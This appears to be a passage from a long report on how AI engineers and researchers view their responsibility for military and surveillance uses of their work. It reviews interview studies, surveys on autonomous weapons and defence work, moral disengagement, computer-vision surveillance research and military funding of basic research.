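Modularity limits what engineers regard as part of their problem. They can test whether a module works as documented without finding out who will use it. One participant, who did AI research for the military, worried about bias that he could identify mathematically inside a cyber weapon. He was less concerned about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to aim it at. His usual tools could measure errors in the software, but no test of the software would reveal that an army was choosing its targets unfairly.

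As a product grows, its makers can lose track of who uses it and how. One participant studied how customers used an open-source framework for machine learning. He knew all the current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but after the public release there might be 10,000, and he did not see how anyone could keep track of them. Staff at the virtual-reality company had met most of its customers in person, but the technical lead said this "doesn't scale". Another participant had built a system with a customer at the customer's site, but never learned what happened to it after the prototype.

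These people regretted the loss. Others treated growth as a reason to leave ethics aside, and one feared that raising ethical questions with every customer would drive more of them away. Widder and Nafus observe that participants talked as if a company could know its customers only through personal acquaintance, but a company with 10,000 clients can still ask each of them what the software is for.

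Division of labour separates the people who know how software is used from the people who make decisions about it. At one company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A user-experience researcher who talked to customers thought he might have something to add, but it was not his role. A student building cancer-detection software could not judge the limitations of his data because he did not know what the X-ray machine that produced his images looked like. Another participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to take part in it.

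### What restores responsibility

Many of these engineers did feel responsible for how their work was used when they had some contact with the people affected or expected others to hold them to account. A team building a body scanner held sessions to imagine how someone might have a bad experience with it. Team members also scanned one another and shared their intensely personal reactions. The participant who described this credited good relations within the team rather than anything the company had done. Another company offered its machine-learning framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address. A participant preferred the latter because the company would then know who its users were.

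Knowing the customer is of limited use for dual-use AI because the customer is often not the person at risk. Engineers who get to know a border agency will learn what its officers want from a camera, but they may never hear from the people the camera films.

Concern for reputation can make engineers care about people they will never meet. One company cancelled a contract after widespread reports that the customer was using a team's framework unethically. The participant who described this thought that a company's owners act because the public's view of their "moral compass" affects profits. Some participants also worried about their own reputations. But this pressure depends on publicity, so it does little about classified projects or unreported harms.

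Friends and relatives could be blunter than colleagues. When one participant, who worked on a general-purpose framework, told people about the job, they replied that it meant getting people killed with drones. The participant wondered how fair that was but admitted, "You can't say it's not true because it is true." Another could not say whether the US Army used the company's framework, and wanted the employer to tell staff where their software went and for what purpose.

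Looking at the data herself changed one engineer's mind about a project. Her team often used computer vision to automate quality control, and a potential client asked it to track the actions of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She watched the videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realized the software would report that a worker taking a break was doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client lost interest. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who had inspected the videos. They regard the delay as a quiet form of resistance, and find it telling that a well-paid AI developer felt unable to object more openly.

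These cases show that engineers who seem indifferent at work are often capable of concern, but they are weaker evidence that modularity causes the indifference. Widder and Nafus did not compare similar engineers in more and less modular jobs, and people who prefer not to think about customers may choose jobs far from them. Companies also have a financial reason to stop ethical questions from slowing sales, however they organize their code. Still, fixed indifference would not explain why the developer who heard about drones from acquaintances saw the same job differently when someone outside work asked about it.

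### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus interpret their interviews using an idea from Lucy Suchman's *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2000). Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for twenty years inside a multinational technology company, criticized "design from nowhere", in which designers treat a product as an object they can separate from its origins and ship to anyone. She also described "detached intimacy", in which engineers become deeply involved with their colleagues and employer but lose touch with outsiders who might challenge them. They then tend to feel answerable only to their employer.

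Located accountability means answering for one's own part with the partial knowledge one's position allows. Suchman argued that limited knowledge does not remove responsibility. Because people always see the world from a particular position, she argued, they are personally responsible for what they see and build from there. She also considered control over a technology an illusion, and thought developers should give up the idea and ask at each step how to proceed responsibly.

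Suchman's own example comes from a large law firm, where her team was designing software to help staff who coded documents for a database. The firm's lawyers called this work mindless, but the researchers found that it required a good deal of judgement. Then the firm's director of technology told them in confidence that senior managers were considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the document coders' supervisor. The team had little power over the decision, but it did control how it described the work. It kept the secret, but went over its forthcoming progress report with the supervisor to check that it represented her operation fairly, and stressed the skill involved when presenting the report to management. The staff also cut their own costs, and their jobs seemed safe when Suchman wrote, though she did not claim that the presentation had saved them.

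Widder and Nafus use the idea to criticize ethics checklists that assume each engineer can see and control the whole chain. They suggest several alternatives, which differ in how much modularity people would have to give up. The mildest proposal builds on model cards, short documents that describe a model's characteristics and limitations. Each developer who handled the model would add to its card, and managers would decide who had to fill in which part. Companies could adopt this easily, but it would give people outside the supply chain no way to contribute.

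A more demanding proposal is to strengthen the connections between companies. Customers would routinely ask whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it had been paid fairly, just as buyers of physical goods already ask similar questions. Contracts could oblige suppliers to answer. Engineers would also consider what their design made easier or harder, instead of whether they had full control over a use. One participant's team had already done this by removing parts of its toolkit that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into face recognition, which identifies them. Users could still train a recognition model themselves, but it took more work.

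The most radical proposal is to abandon modularity and build each system together with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus point to a project with community healthcare workers in North Carolina on fair access to vaccines for Black and Latino communities. The developers held weekly meetings for 19 months and biweekly ones for another six to create a patient intake form, though they could have used an off-the-shelf one. Few companies would accept that pace. A supplier of dual-use AI could also spend 19 months working just as closely with an army and produce a better weapon. Close collaboration makes engineers more answerable for harm only if the people who might be harmed have a say.

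### Other interviews with AI developers

Orr and Davis (2020) found a similar pattern in Australian interviews from before the current wave of AI models. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, they spoke to 21 people, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. Participants spread responsibility widely. They said that laws, employers and clients set limits on their work, and that users and the machines themselves shaped what happened afterwards. One participant said that someone always tells you "what to do, not how to do it". Orr and Davis call the participants "constrained autonomous agents" because they carried out other people's plans but made technical decisions that those people did not understand.

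Some participants relied on their employer's ethics without knowing much about it. One called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said that its motto drove the whole operation, but could not remember what the motto's acronyms stood for. A participant who built autonomous weapons had a more definite framework in just war theory, a philosophical tradition about when states may fight and whom they may kill, which was also part of the employer's philosophy. A person can therefore accept an organization's limits and still have thought about them.

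*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) drew on a larger and more international group. Tricia Griffin interviewed 40 developers in 2022, recruiting them mostly through LinkedIn. Nearly half were women, and only one worked in defence. The team published two papers on these same interviews, one about developers' authority and one about their practical wisdom, so the papers do not independently confirm each other.

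Of the 37 developers Griffin asked, 27 had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with data or a model in the previous five years. Most often they had turned, or would turn, to trusted colleagues. Nine said there was nowhere to go for help, and only one would have asked the community affected by the system. One developer analysed a credit model, found that it lent much less to women than to men, and told a manager, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is."

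The same interviews give a rough measure of developers' power. Griffin asked 37 of the 40 developers whether they could pause a project or withdraw a module to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Developers agreed that they had more authority before deployment than after.

The most recent study gives less reason for optimism about what engineers can do. The University of Manchester's September announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), says that Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations, but does not give the number of interviews. Participants easily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many could describe safeguards they wanted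 but felt unable to introduce. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They blame deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed, and are planning a larger survey to test the findings.

The Manchester engineers seem to have had less power than the 17 developers who could stop a project, but the two results are compatible. Vlasceanu's participants said that raising concerns hurt them professionally, so a developer who has permission to stop a project may still expect that doing so would harm their career.

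### Excuses or accurate reports

The interviews don't settle whether developers who place responsibility elsewhere are making excuses or describing their situation correctly. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* offers a general argument that their description is correct. It argues that researchers often have no institutional means of influencing how armies and surveillance agencies deploy their work, and attributes this to a growing separation between where AI research is done and where it is used. If that is right, teaching researchers to reflect on ethics will not help much, because they will understand the problem but still be unable to affect it.

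*Excuses, excuses* defends developers' capacity for responsibility more than it condemns their conduct. It argues that companies unjustifiably treat developers as central to making AI but marginal as moral agents. Interviews provide evidence that developers see their responsibility as extending beyond their job. They lack a professional community that would examine their ethical choices as closely as it examines their models.

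Several interviewees accurately described limits on their work, but those limits reduce their responsibility less than they suppose. Open-source developers cannot control what people do with code after release, but they decide what to release, and the team that removed tools for face recognition used that power. A university researcher may have no say in deployment but can ask a funder about it beforehand. One academic told Orr and Davis that researchers had to be careful about the terms of corporate funding, including where others would use the research. An engineer who says no hours are set aside for ethics is describing the job accurately, but an employer's job description cannot determine what the engineer owes to other people.

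How to judge a claim of ignorance depends on how the person came to be ignorant. The participant who could not say whether the US Army used the framework would have liked to know, while the technical lead at the virtual-reality company welcomed a process that would keep him away from users. Both could truthfully say that they knew little about how their work was used, but only the technical lead used that ignorance for his own comfort, which made his accurate account an excuse as well.

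In *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University article about her doctoral research, Griffin agrees that the law should hold the companies that deploy AI, or their chief executives, responsible, but she thinks developers should still have to explain their choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody had set its parameters, she says, but the public debate never included the developers. Her distinction is sensible because a developer with little power bears less responsibility than an executive, but can usually say which options were available and why they chose one of them.

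Researchers cannot tell from interviews alone how much power any of these people had. They would need to compare what engineers said they could not do with company records of who had objected and what happened next.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding agents, which plan, write and test software on instruction, now divide the work in another way. An engineer may know little about a module because an agent wrote it, even if the module is entirely the engineer's own project.

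The best evidence that dividing up the work weakens people's sense of ownership comes from an experiment with students. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and their colleagues at the University of New South Wales gave beginners three short programming tasks. Some could use ChatGPT, while the others had only a conventional web search. Among the 55 students analysed, those with ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for the others. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the tasks but remembered less about them, both immediately and two days later. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups, ChatGPT probably caused the difference.

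Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied more advanced students on a much larger task. In a course at a Latin American university, 18 pairs had one week to build an application with coding agents. The researchers surveyed 33 of the students and examined their project records. On average, students credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and most could neither explain the code to a colleague nor modify it without the agent. Their sense of ownership was stronger among those who had read more of the generated code, but it was unrelated to the agent's recorded share of the work. Reading the code may have created a sense of ownership, as watching the videos did for the engineer on the garment project, or students who already cared about their code may have read more of it.

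There is less evidence about working engineers. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects public statements by well-known programmers. One, Ronacher, writes, "I still treat every line as my responsibility." Another says he no longer reads most of the code. In 15 interviews about security for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), some developers accepted personal responsibility for the safety of AI-generated code, while others were unsure who was accountable or relied on their team's review process. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service for coding assistants make developers accountable for whatever the agents produce, and called for research on how developers understand those terms.

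These studies all concern ownership of code, or responsibility for its quality and security. Nobody appears to have measured whether professional engineers feel less responsible for downstream use when AI writes their software. The effect could go either way. An engineer who no longer writes code might spend more time deciding what a system is for and who should have it, which would make its use harder to ignore. But engineers can delegate those decisions too. The students in Pinto's course were supposed to write the specifications themselves to stay in control of what they were building, but agents wrote 69% of them, sometimes from a prompt of only a few words.

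## Which military and surveillance uses engineers accept, and why

Several research teams have asked AI professionals which uses of their work they can accept. Most respondents were willing to help the military forecast extreme weather, but far fewer approved of building a machine that selects whom to kill without human input.

### From supply chains to autonomous weapons

The oldest of these surveys has the best response rate of those sent to individual engineers and researchers. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 responded between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Each said whether they supported or opposed other researchers doing two of three kinds of military work, picked at random, in the country where they worked. Fifty-eight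 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, while 20% strongly opposed surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% strongly opposed logistics software. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for the weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics.

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. From March to May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 (4%) replied. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than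 a quarter were negative. A later CSET summary dates the survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%, but only the preparatory focus groups took place in 2019.

In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent read about one defence project that their employer might bid for, chosen at random from five. One project used machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, and 86% of those who read about it were willing to work on it. Another used augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, and 42% were willing to work on it. Whether the project served the United States alone or its allies as well made no clear difference.

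For *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy research organization RAND ran a larger survey from December 2020 to April 2021. It covered engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer-science departments, and received 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1%. According to CSET, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. AI that recommended lethal force and left the decision to a human also caused concern, though respondents were significantly more comfortable with systems that soldiers supervised. ExecutiveGov reported that about a third of respondents at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Comfort also varied with the amount of destruction and with physical distance from the battlefield.

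Engineers seem to judge a military use less by how close it is to combat than by whether it would help kill people and whether it would do anyone any good. Intercepting unmanned weapons by force is a combat use, but RAND's respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with using AI for it, probably because the target is a machine. Back-office administration is about as far from combat as military work can be, yet Aiken and colleagues found people less willing to work on it than on forecasting extreme weather.

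RAND asked people whether they were comfortable with a use, Zhang's team asked whether they approved of others working on it, and Aiken's team at CSET asked whether they would work on it themselves. A person can be comfortable with an army having a weapon and still refuse to build it. CSET describes its question as an assessment of behaviour, but the projects it asked about were hypothetical.

Company leaders accept more than engineers do. Bowne, then a serving US military officer, surveyed 111 American AI firms for a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Most respondents were senior executives. About 65% agreed at least somewhat that their firm was comfortable with the Defense Department using its product for lethal purposes, and 11% disagreed. But 77% of the firms had already carried out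 defence contracts, so these figures are weak evidence about firms that avoid military work.

Bowne then interviewed 15 of the respondents. Eleven held posts such as chief executive, and the other four were senior managers. None ruled out military use entirely. Some start-ups would not supply technology for lethal purposes even with a human in control, but most of the others would. An interviewee from a large firm was happy to make the equivalent of cars for the military but would hesitate over tanks. The interviewee said the firm would sell a computer-vision model and leave it to the customer whether to retrain it and fly it on a drone ("that's up to you").

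That line may reduce the firm's share of the blame, because it leaves the customer to complete the weapon. But the weapon can kill as many people with a general detector that an army has adapted as with one built for the purpose.

### How far non-response could move the figures

With response rates this low, the people who did not reply could change any of the headline figures. Suppose a share *r* of those invited responds, a share *a* of the respondents holds some view, and a share *b* of the non-respondents holds it. The share of everyone invited who holds the view is then:

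*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Researchers know *r* and *a* but not *b*. Setting *b* to zero gives the lowest possible figure, and setting it to one gives the highest. The calculation below assumes that every respondent answered each question.

| Survey and fieldwork | Response rate | Headline figure | Possible range among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, September–October 2019 | 17% | 58% strongly oppose work on lethal autonomous weapons | 10% to 93% |
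| Aiken and colleagues, March–May 2020 | 4% | 38% feel positive about Pentagon-funded AI work | 1.5% to 97.5% |
| RAND, December 2020–April 2021 | 1.1% | 71% are uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force | 0.8% to 99.7% |

The extremes are implausible, because people in the same profession are unlikely to divide perfectly by opinion into those who answer surveys and those who do not. But a modest difference could remove the majority in Zhang's survey. There would be no majority if 48% of the researchers who did not answer strongly opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 58% of those who did. In RAND's survey, the two groups would have to differ by about 21 points.

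The direction of any bias is hard to guess. RAND told people in its invitation that the study was about military AI and funded by the Pentagon. Someone who wanted nothing to do with the military might have deleted the invitation, while someone angry about military AI might have welcomed the chance to object. Aiken and colleagues tried invitations that did not mention defence or security, and the response rate hardly changed. But each trial went to only about 300 people and drew around ten replies, too few to show whether different kinds of people were answering. Zhang's team checked public records and found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had less-cited publications.

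Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its totals. Aiken's respondents were randomly assigned to read about storms or soldiers, so the difference between the two groups is not due to who replied. But the groups were small, since the 86% is 18 of 21 people and the 42% is 8 of 19. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 17 to 70 percentage points. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but a gap almost certainly exists among people like those who replied, and the other two surveys show the same pattern.

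These surveys also all predate the large language models that armies now buy and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which may have made defence work more attractive to some engineers. Opposition has not disappeared, however. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 urging limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Zhang's respondents had liked these two uses least.

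### Interesting problems and good jobs

Engineers cite both doing good and professional benefits as reasons for military work. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents to name in their own words the most convincing reason for taking on a Pentagon AI project. About 65% mentioned doing good, usually for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. But when respondents chose from a list of benefits, they most often picked interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources such as data and equipment. The list had no option for advancing science, which may explain part of the difference. People answering an open question may also give the reason that others would most respect.

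Executives described the attraction of defence work in the same way. One told Bowne that the only advantage the Defense Department still had was "cool problems", since it was no longer the biggest or best customer. Another, at a traditional defence contractor, said that "you can almost get addicted to the heart of the mission", and that many employees stayed for the problems and the mission even though they could earn more elsewhere.

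An engineer may want a job because the problem is interesting, but that does not show that the job is right. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. Engineers who work in that order will find it hard to stop, because the customer already has the technology by the time they ask how it will be used.

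For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. They recruited through university departments and online forums, so the response rate is unknown, but the invitation described a study of job preferences and did not mention the military. Respondents ranked pay highest of six considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01.

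In the main results, which cover 90 fourth-year students and new graduates, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents guessed that only 17% of people in their field shared such concerns. Among men, 58% were unconcerned, compared with 30% of everyone else.

Abdalla and colleagues also presented respondents with cases where a company they had applied to did something they said they objected to, and only 55% then said they were less likely to apply. Those worried about military use often said it depended on their team's work. One would not turn down a company merely for providing cloud services to an army, but would consider it when deciding whether to accept a job. Canadians more often said they were desperate for work, and Americans more often mentioned pay and career progression. A student who can't pay the rent has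 a better excuse than one who wants a famous name on a résumé, but a ranking of priorities doesn't show which reason a student had.

### Defending the country

The most common moral reason for military work is national defence. One chief executive told Bowne that AI firms and the military were on the same team, and that of course the military should have the best weapons. Another interviewee said nobody was a fan of war, but if there was going to be one, the United States should have the best armed forces. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, wrote in August 2020 that people who send others into danger owe them the tools they need (quoted by Aiken and colleagues).

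ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 90% of RAND's respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. Few of the engineers who reject particular projects are therefore pacifists. But an engineer can consistently accept national defence without accepting everything a defence ministry does. The same engineer might help to defend Poland, for example, but refuse to help with a drone strike in a country that has attacked nobody.

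The appeal to defence is most persuasive to engineers who already accept military work. Among Aiken and colleagues' respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Of that second group, 45% said they would be more willing if the work had no combat use. Background also plays a part. In RAND's survey, almost 20% of the contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2% of those from Silicon Valley.

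Leaders of defence start-ups often describe the rest of the industry as hostile. According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, said Silicon Valley believed that the military should not have these technologies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir instead traces the separation of commercial innovation from defence to a dinner that preceded two decades of mergers among military contractors. Bowne's interviews fit Sankar's account better, because the executives complained much more about slow contracts, obscure accounting rules and the risk of losing their intellectual property than about ethics. Some companies that do not sell to the military may have been deterred by the paperwork.

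### Leaving the decision to elected governments

Some engineers argue that in a democracy, voters and their representatives should decide how to use force, and that a programmer has no special right to overrule them. Karp made a version of this argument in his 2020 letter, asking whether society wanted a small group of engineers to settle its most important moral questions as well as write its software. Several of Bowne's interviewees added that the military, unlike their commercial customers, had to obey the law of armed conflict, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

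Many engineers assign responsibility mainly to governments. When Aiken and colleagues asked who should deal with the negative consequences of new AI technologies, nearly everyone named national governments and ranked them as the most responsible. Individual researchers came last. Respondents who trusted the American government more were also more positive about working for the Pentagon.

However, engineers have little trust in the military. Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they trusted various institutions to develop AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, whereas the American public had given it 1.56. The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 have had a modest effect. Two-thirds of Aiken's respondents were not at all familiar with them, and after receiving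 a link to them, more than half said the principles did not change their willingness.

The argument from democracy correctly rules out secretly disabling a weapon because an engineer dislikes the government's foreign policy. But an engineer who declines a job does not overrule elected officials, who can decide what the country's army may do without deciding that a particular civilian must help. Engineers who use the argument would also have to support governments they voted against, and some of them may have had only the current one in mind.

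### Precision that spares civilians

Some engineers claim that better weapons are more humane. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers, because they need not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said in a 2025 talk that there was nothing morally superior about a landmine that could not distinguish a school bus from enemy armour. The Ukrainian student who added civilians to a drone detector's training data was acting on a similar idea.

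If an army is going to attack a target anyway, a weapon that hits only the target is better than one that also destroys the house next door. Engineers can measure part of a weapon's accuracy, for example by testing how often a detector mistakes a tractor for a tank. But accuracy doesn't protect a person whom the army has wrongly chosen as a target. A cheaper and more accurate weapon may also lead commanders to approve strikes they would otherwise have rejected, so total deaths could rise even as deaths per strike fall. An engineer who relies on this argument needs to know how the customer selects targets and how many more attacks the weapon makes possible, but few engineers can find out.

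### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson heard most of these arguments in the 1980s from people who designed nuclear weapons. He had campaigned against such weapons before he began the fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that he described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He could not enter classified areas, so he interviewed scientists, lived among them and attended their churches.

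Many of the scientists at Livermore surprised Gusterson. They included both conservatives and liberals, some of whom had opposed the Vietnam War, and many were regular churchgoers. They had often chosen the laboratory for its equipment, interesting physics and freedom from the academic race to publish. They shared a belief that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, and Gusterson treats this belief as the laboratory's central axiom.

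Newcomers who arrived without this belief absorbed it over years of work, as secrecy kept them closer to colleagues than to outsiders and taking part in a nuclear test marked their acceptance as full members. Gusterson thought the laboratory had taught weapons scientists a different way of applying their consciences, one that made their work seem responsible. Other writers had suggested that the scientists must be suppressing their consciences.

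The comparison with AI has an important limit, because armies now use AI to find targets, whereas a nuclear designer could truthfully say that no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An engineer who works on targeting cannot count on deterrence to prevent the software's use, and must believe that at least some of the killing is justified. But Gusterson's explanation of how people come to hold such beliefs probably applies to both groups. Aiken and colleagues found that people with experience of Pentagon projects felt more positive about them. The work may have changed their views, or people with favourable views may have chosen the work.

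### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave a more critical account of how people live with harmful work. He held that people normally avoid breaking their own standards because they would feel guilty. He described eight mechanisms by which they switch those standards off while taking part in harm, and called this moral disengagement.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Engineering example |
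|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | A developer of software for tracking peaceful protesters thinks of it as protecting the public |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | A client that wants to monitor garment workers calls it "object tracking" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | A camera network seems mild to its designer because another country's is more intrusive |
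| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the responsibility on someone in authority | A student in Abdalla and colleagues' survey hopes that legislators will deal with the problem |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility over a group | Each of 200 programmers on a targeting system regards it as the team's decision |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores the damage or plays it down | An engineer quotes a face matcher's average accuracy and never asks what happened to those it misidentified |
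| Dehumanization | Stops seeing the victims as people | Someone reviewing drone footage comes to think of the people in it as "detections" |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims | A student says of products that damage users' mental health that "People need more self control" |

Abdalla and colleagues classified explanations from 18% of their respondents as moral disengagement, making it the most common category. Respondents played down harm especially often when discussing privacy. One student felt protected knowing that companies were collecting data on millions of other people too, and asked what was the worst they could do.

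A serious objection to the concept is that it assumes the work is wrong. Someone who says that guided missiles kill fewer bystanders than artillery is making an advantageous comparison, but may also be right. Someone who says that legislators should regulate surveillance is moving responsibility to an authority, but regulating surveillance is part of a legislator's job. Every good argument for a harmful act will resemble one of Bandura's mechanisms. A psychologist who opposes the arms trade could therefore diagnose disengagement in any engineer who defends it, while one who supports the trade could diagnose it in engineers who refuse to help a country under attack and play down the harm to its people.

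The student survey shows how hard it is to tell moral disengagement from sincere approval. One respondent said that spying on others was "a patriotic duty". This would fit Bandura's moral justification, but Abdalla and colleagues reported it among students whose values agreed with those of the technology companies. That was fair, because a student who sees nothing wrong with spying has no moral standard to suspend.

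Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by judging people against their own standards. Some of the students who approved of spying on foreigners objected to spying on Americans, or hated companies collecting data about themselves. They evidently value privacy, so an interviewer could ask why that doesn't extend to foreigners. A considered answer about wartime enemies would suggest a real moral position, while changing the subject would suggest disengagement. The interviewer could also ask what would change the person's mind. An engineer who supports a missile because it spares civilians should support it less after learning that it does not. A few typed sentences in a survey rarely give researchers enough information to distinguish a moral position from disengagement.

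### Surveillance and the vocabulary of computer vision

Engineers appear more divided over surveillance than over weapons. Zhang and colleagues' respondents were, on average, only slightly opposed to it, but they were asked about intelligence agencies, and the customer matters. When Aiken and colleagues asked people to rate American government bodies, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border agency, received the lowest ratings. Ratings of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, were slightly unfavourable. The Navy, which has far more weapons than either, was rated more favourably than both.

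People who feel strongly about privacy don't always choose where to work on that basis. In the student survey, 22% said they would be strongly concerned about working for a company that invaded people's privacy, though they guessed that only 1% of their field would be. Yet many who were worried about privacy told Abdalla and colleagues that they cared more about the salary and prestige of large technology companies.

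Much of the research behind surveillance technology never mentions surveillance. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined three decades of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and the patents that cited them. They closely read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, and used automated searches on the rest. About nine in ten of the papers they read described methods for extracting data about humans, most often about their bodies or body parts. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

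They also found that authors often avoided saying that their methods were for observing people. Papers called humans "objects" and did not discuss them separately from cars or furniture. YOLO's list of categories also puts "person" alongside dogs and chairs. Most authors probably mean nothing by this, since "object" is the normal technical term for whatever a detector finds and saves them from writing a new sentence for every category. But the habit has the same effect as a deliberate euphemism, because a student can spend years learning to track objects without reading that the objects are people who may not want to be tracked.

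The study shows that computer vision is closely connected to surveillance, but not that most papers in the field are harmful. A self-driving car has to detect human bodies to avoid them, and a hospital may want to know when a patient has fallen. Patents describe what companies have thought of doing, and many never become products. Part of the fivefold increase must also come from the growth of computer vision. But the results undermine the idea that surveillance depends on a few unusual research groups, and a vision researcher who assumes that such work happens elsewhere is quite likely mistaken.

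### Military grants described as basic research

Many researchers who would not build a weapon are happy to take military money for basic research, which has no particular application in view. In one of Aiken and colleagues' pilot surveys, people were more positive about Pentagon grants for basic research than for applied research. A majority in the full survey said they would be more willing to accept the money if it were restricted to basic research.

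In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) doubt that the distinction matters this much morally. They collected 7,187 documents in which the Defense Department invited grant applications between 2007 and 2023. They used software to sort the documents by topic and group successive versions of the same call, then read selected documents closely.

Funding calls for basic research often named military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a prestigious award for university scientists, was for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but the research had to relate to long-term national security needs. According to the call, studies of neural activity could lead to devices connecting "warfighters" with AI agents. An Army call for work on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, mentioned helping artillery find targets. Another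 call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Some calls combined basic and applied research without saying which was which.

Widder and colleagues argue that the label gives researchers "moral wiggle room". An applicant can think of a project as pure science while describing its military value to improve the chances of a grant. Academics also influence the Defense Department, which writes its calls for proposals around what they already want to study. The label can shape a university's policies too. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh receives 42% of its research funding from the department. In a debate there about military money, research unrelated to weapons was defined broadly enough to include Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university had not put any weapons on it.

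The funding calls are better evidence of what the department hopes to buy than of what researchers do, since a winning applicant may spend the money on mathematics that no army ever uses. Widder and colleagues chose documents for close reading and did not count how many mentioned the battlefield, so their examples cannot show how common those mentions are. Military-funded basic research has also produced major civilian benefits, and one of Aiken's respondents cited the internet and GPS as reasons to accept the funding.

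Still, grant applicants have a weaker claim to ignorance than someone who publishes a free software library, because the calls are public and applicants have to study them carefully to write a successful proposal. A professor who applies to a programme that mentions artillery cannot plausibly be surprised when the Army takes an interest in the results. But a doctoral student who joins the project a year later may never have seen the call. Only 17% of the AI professionals who responded to Aiken and colleagues said they always knew who was paying for their work.

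## How frontier-lab staff see their part in catastrophic risk

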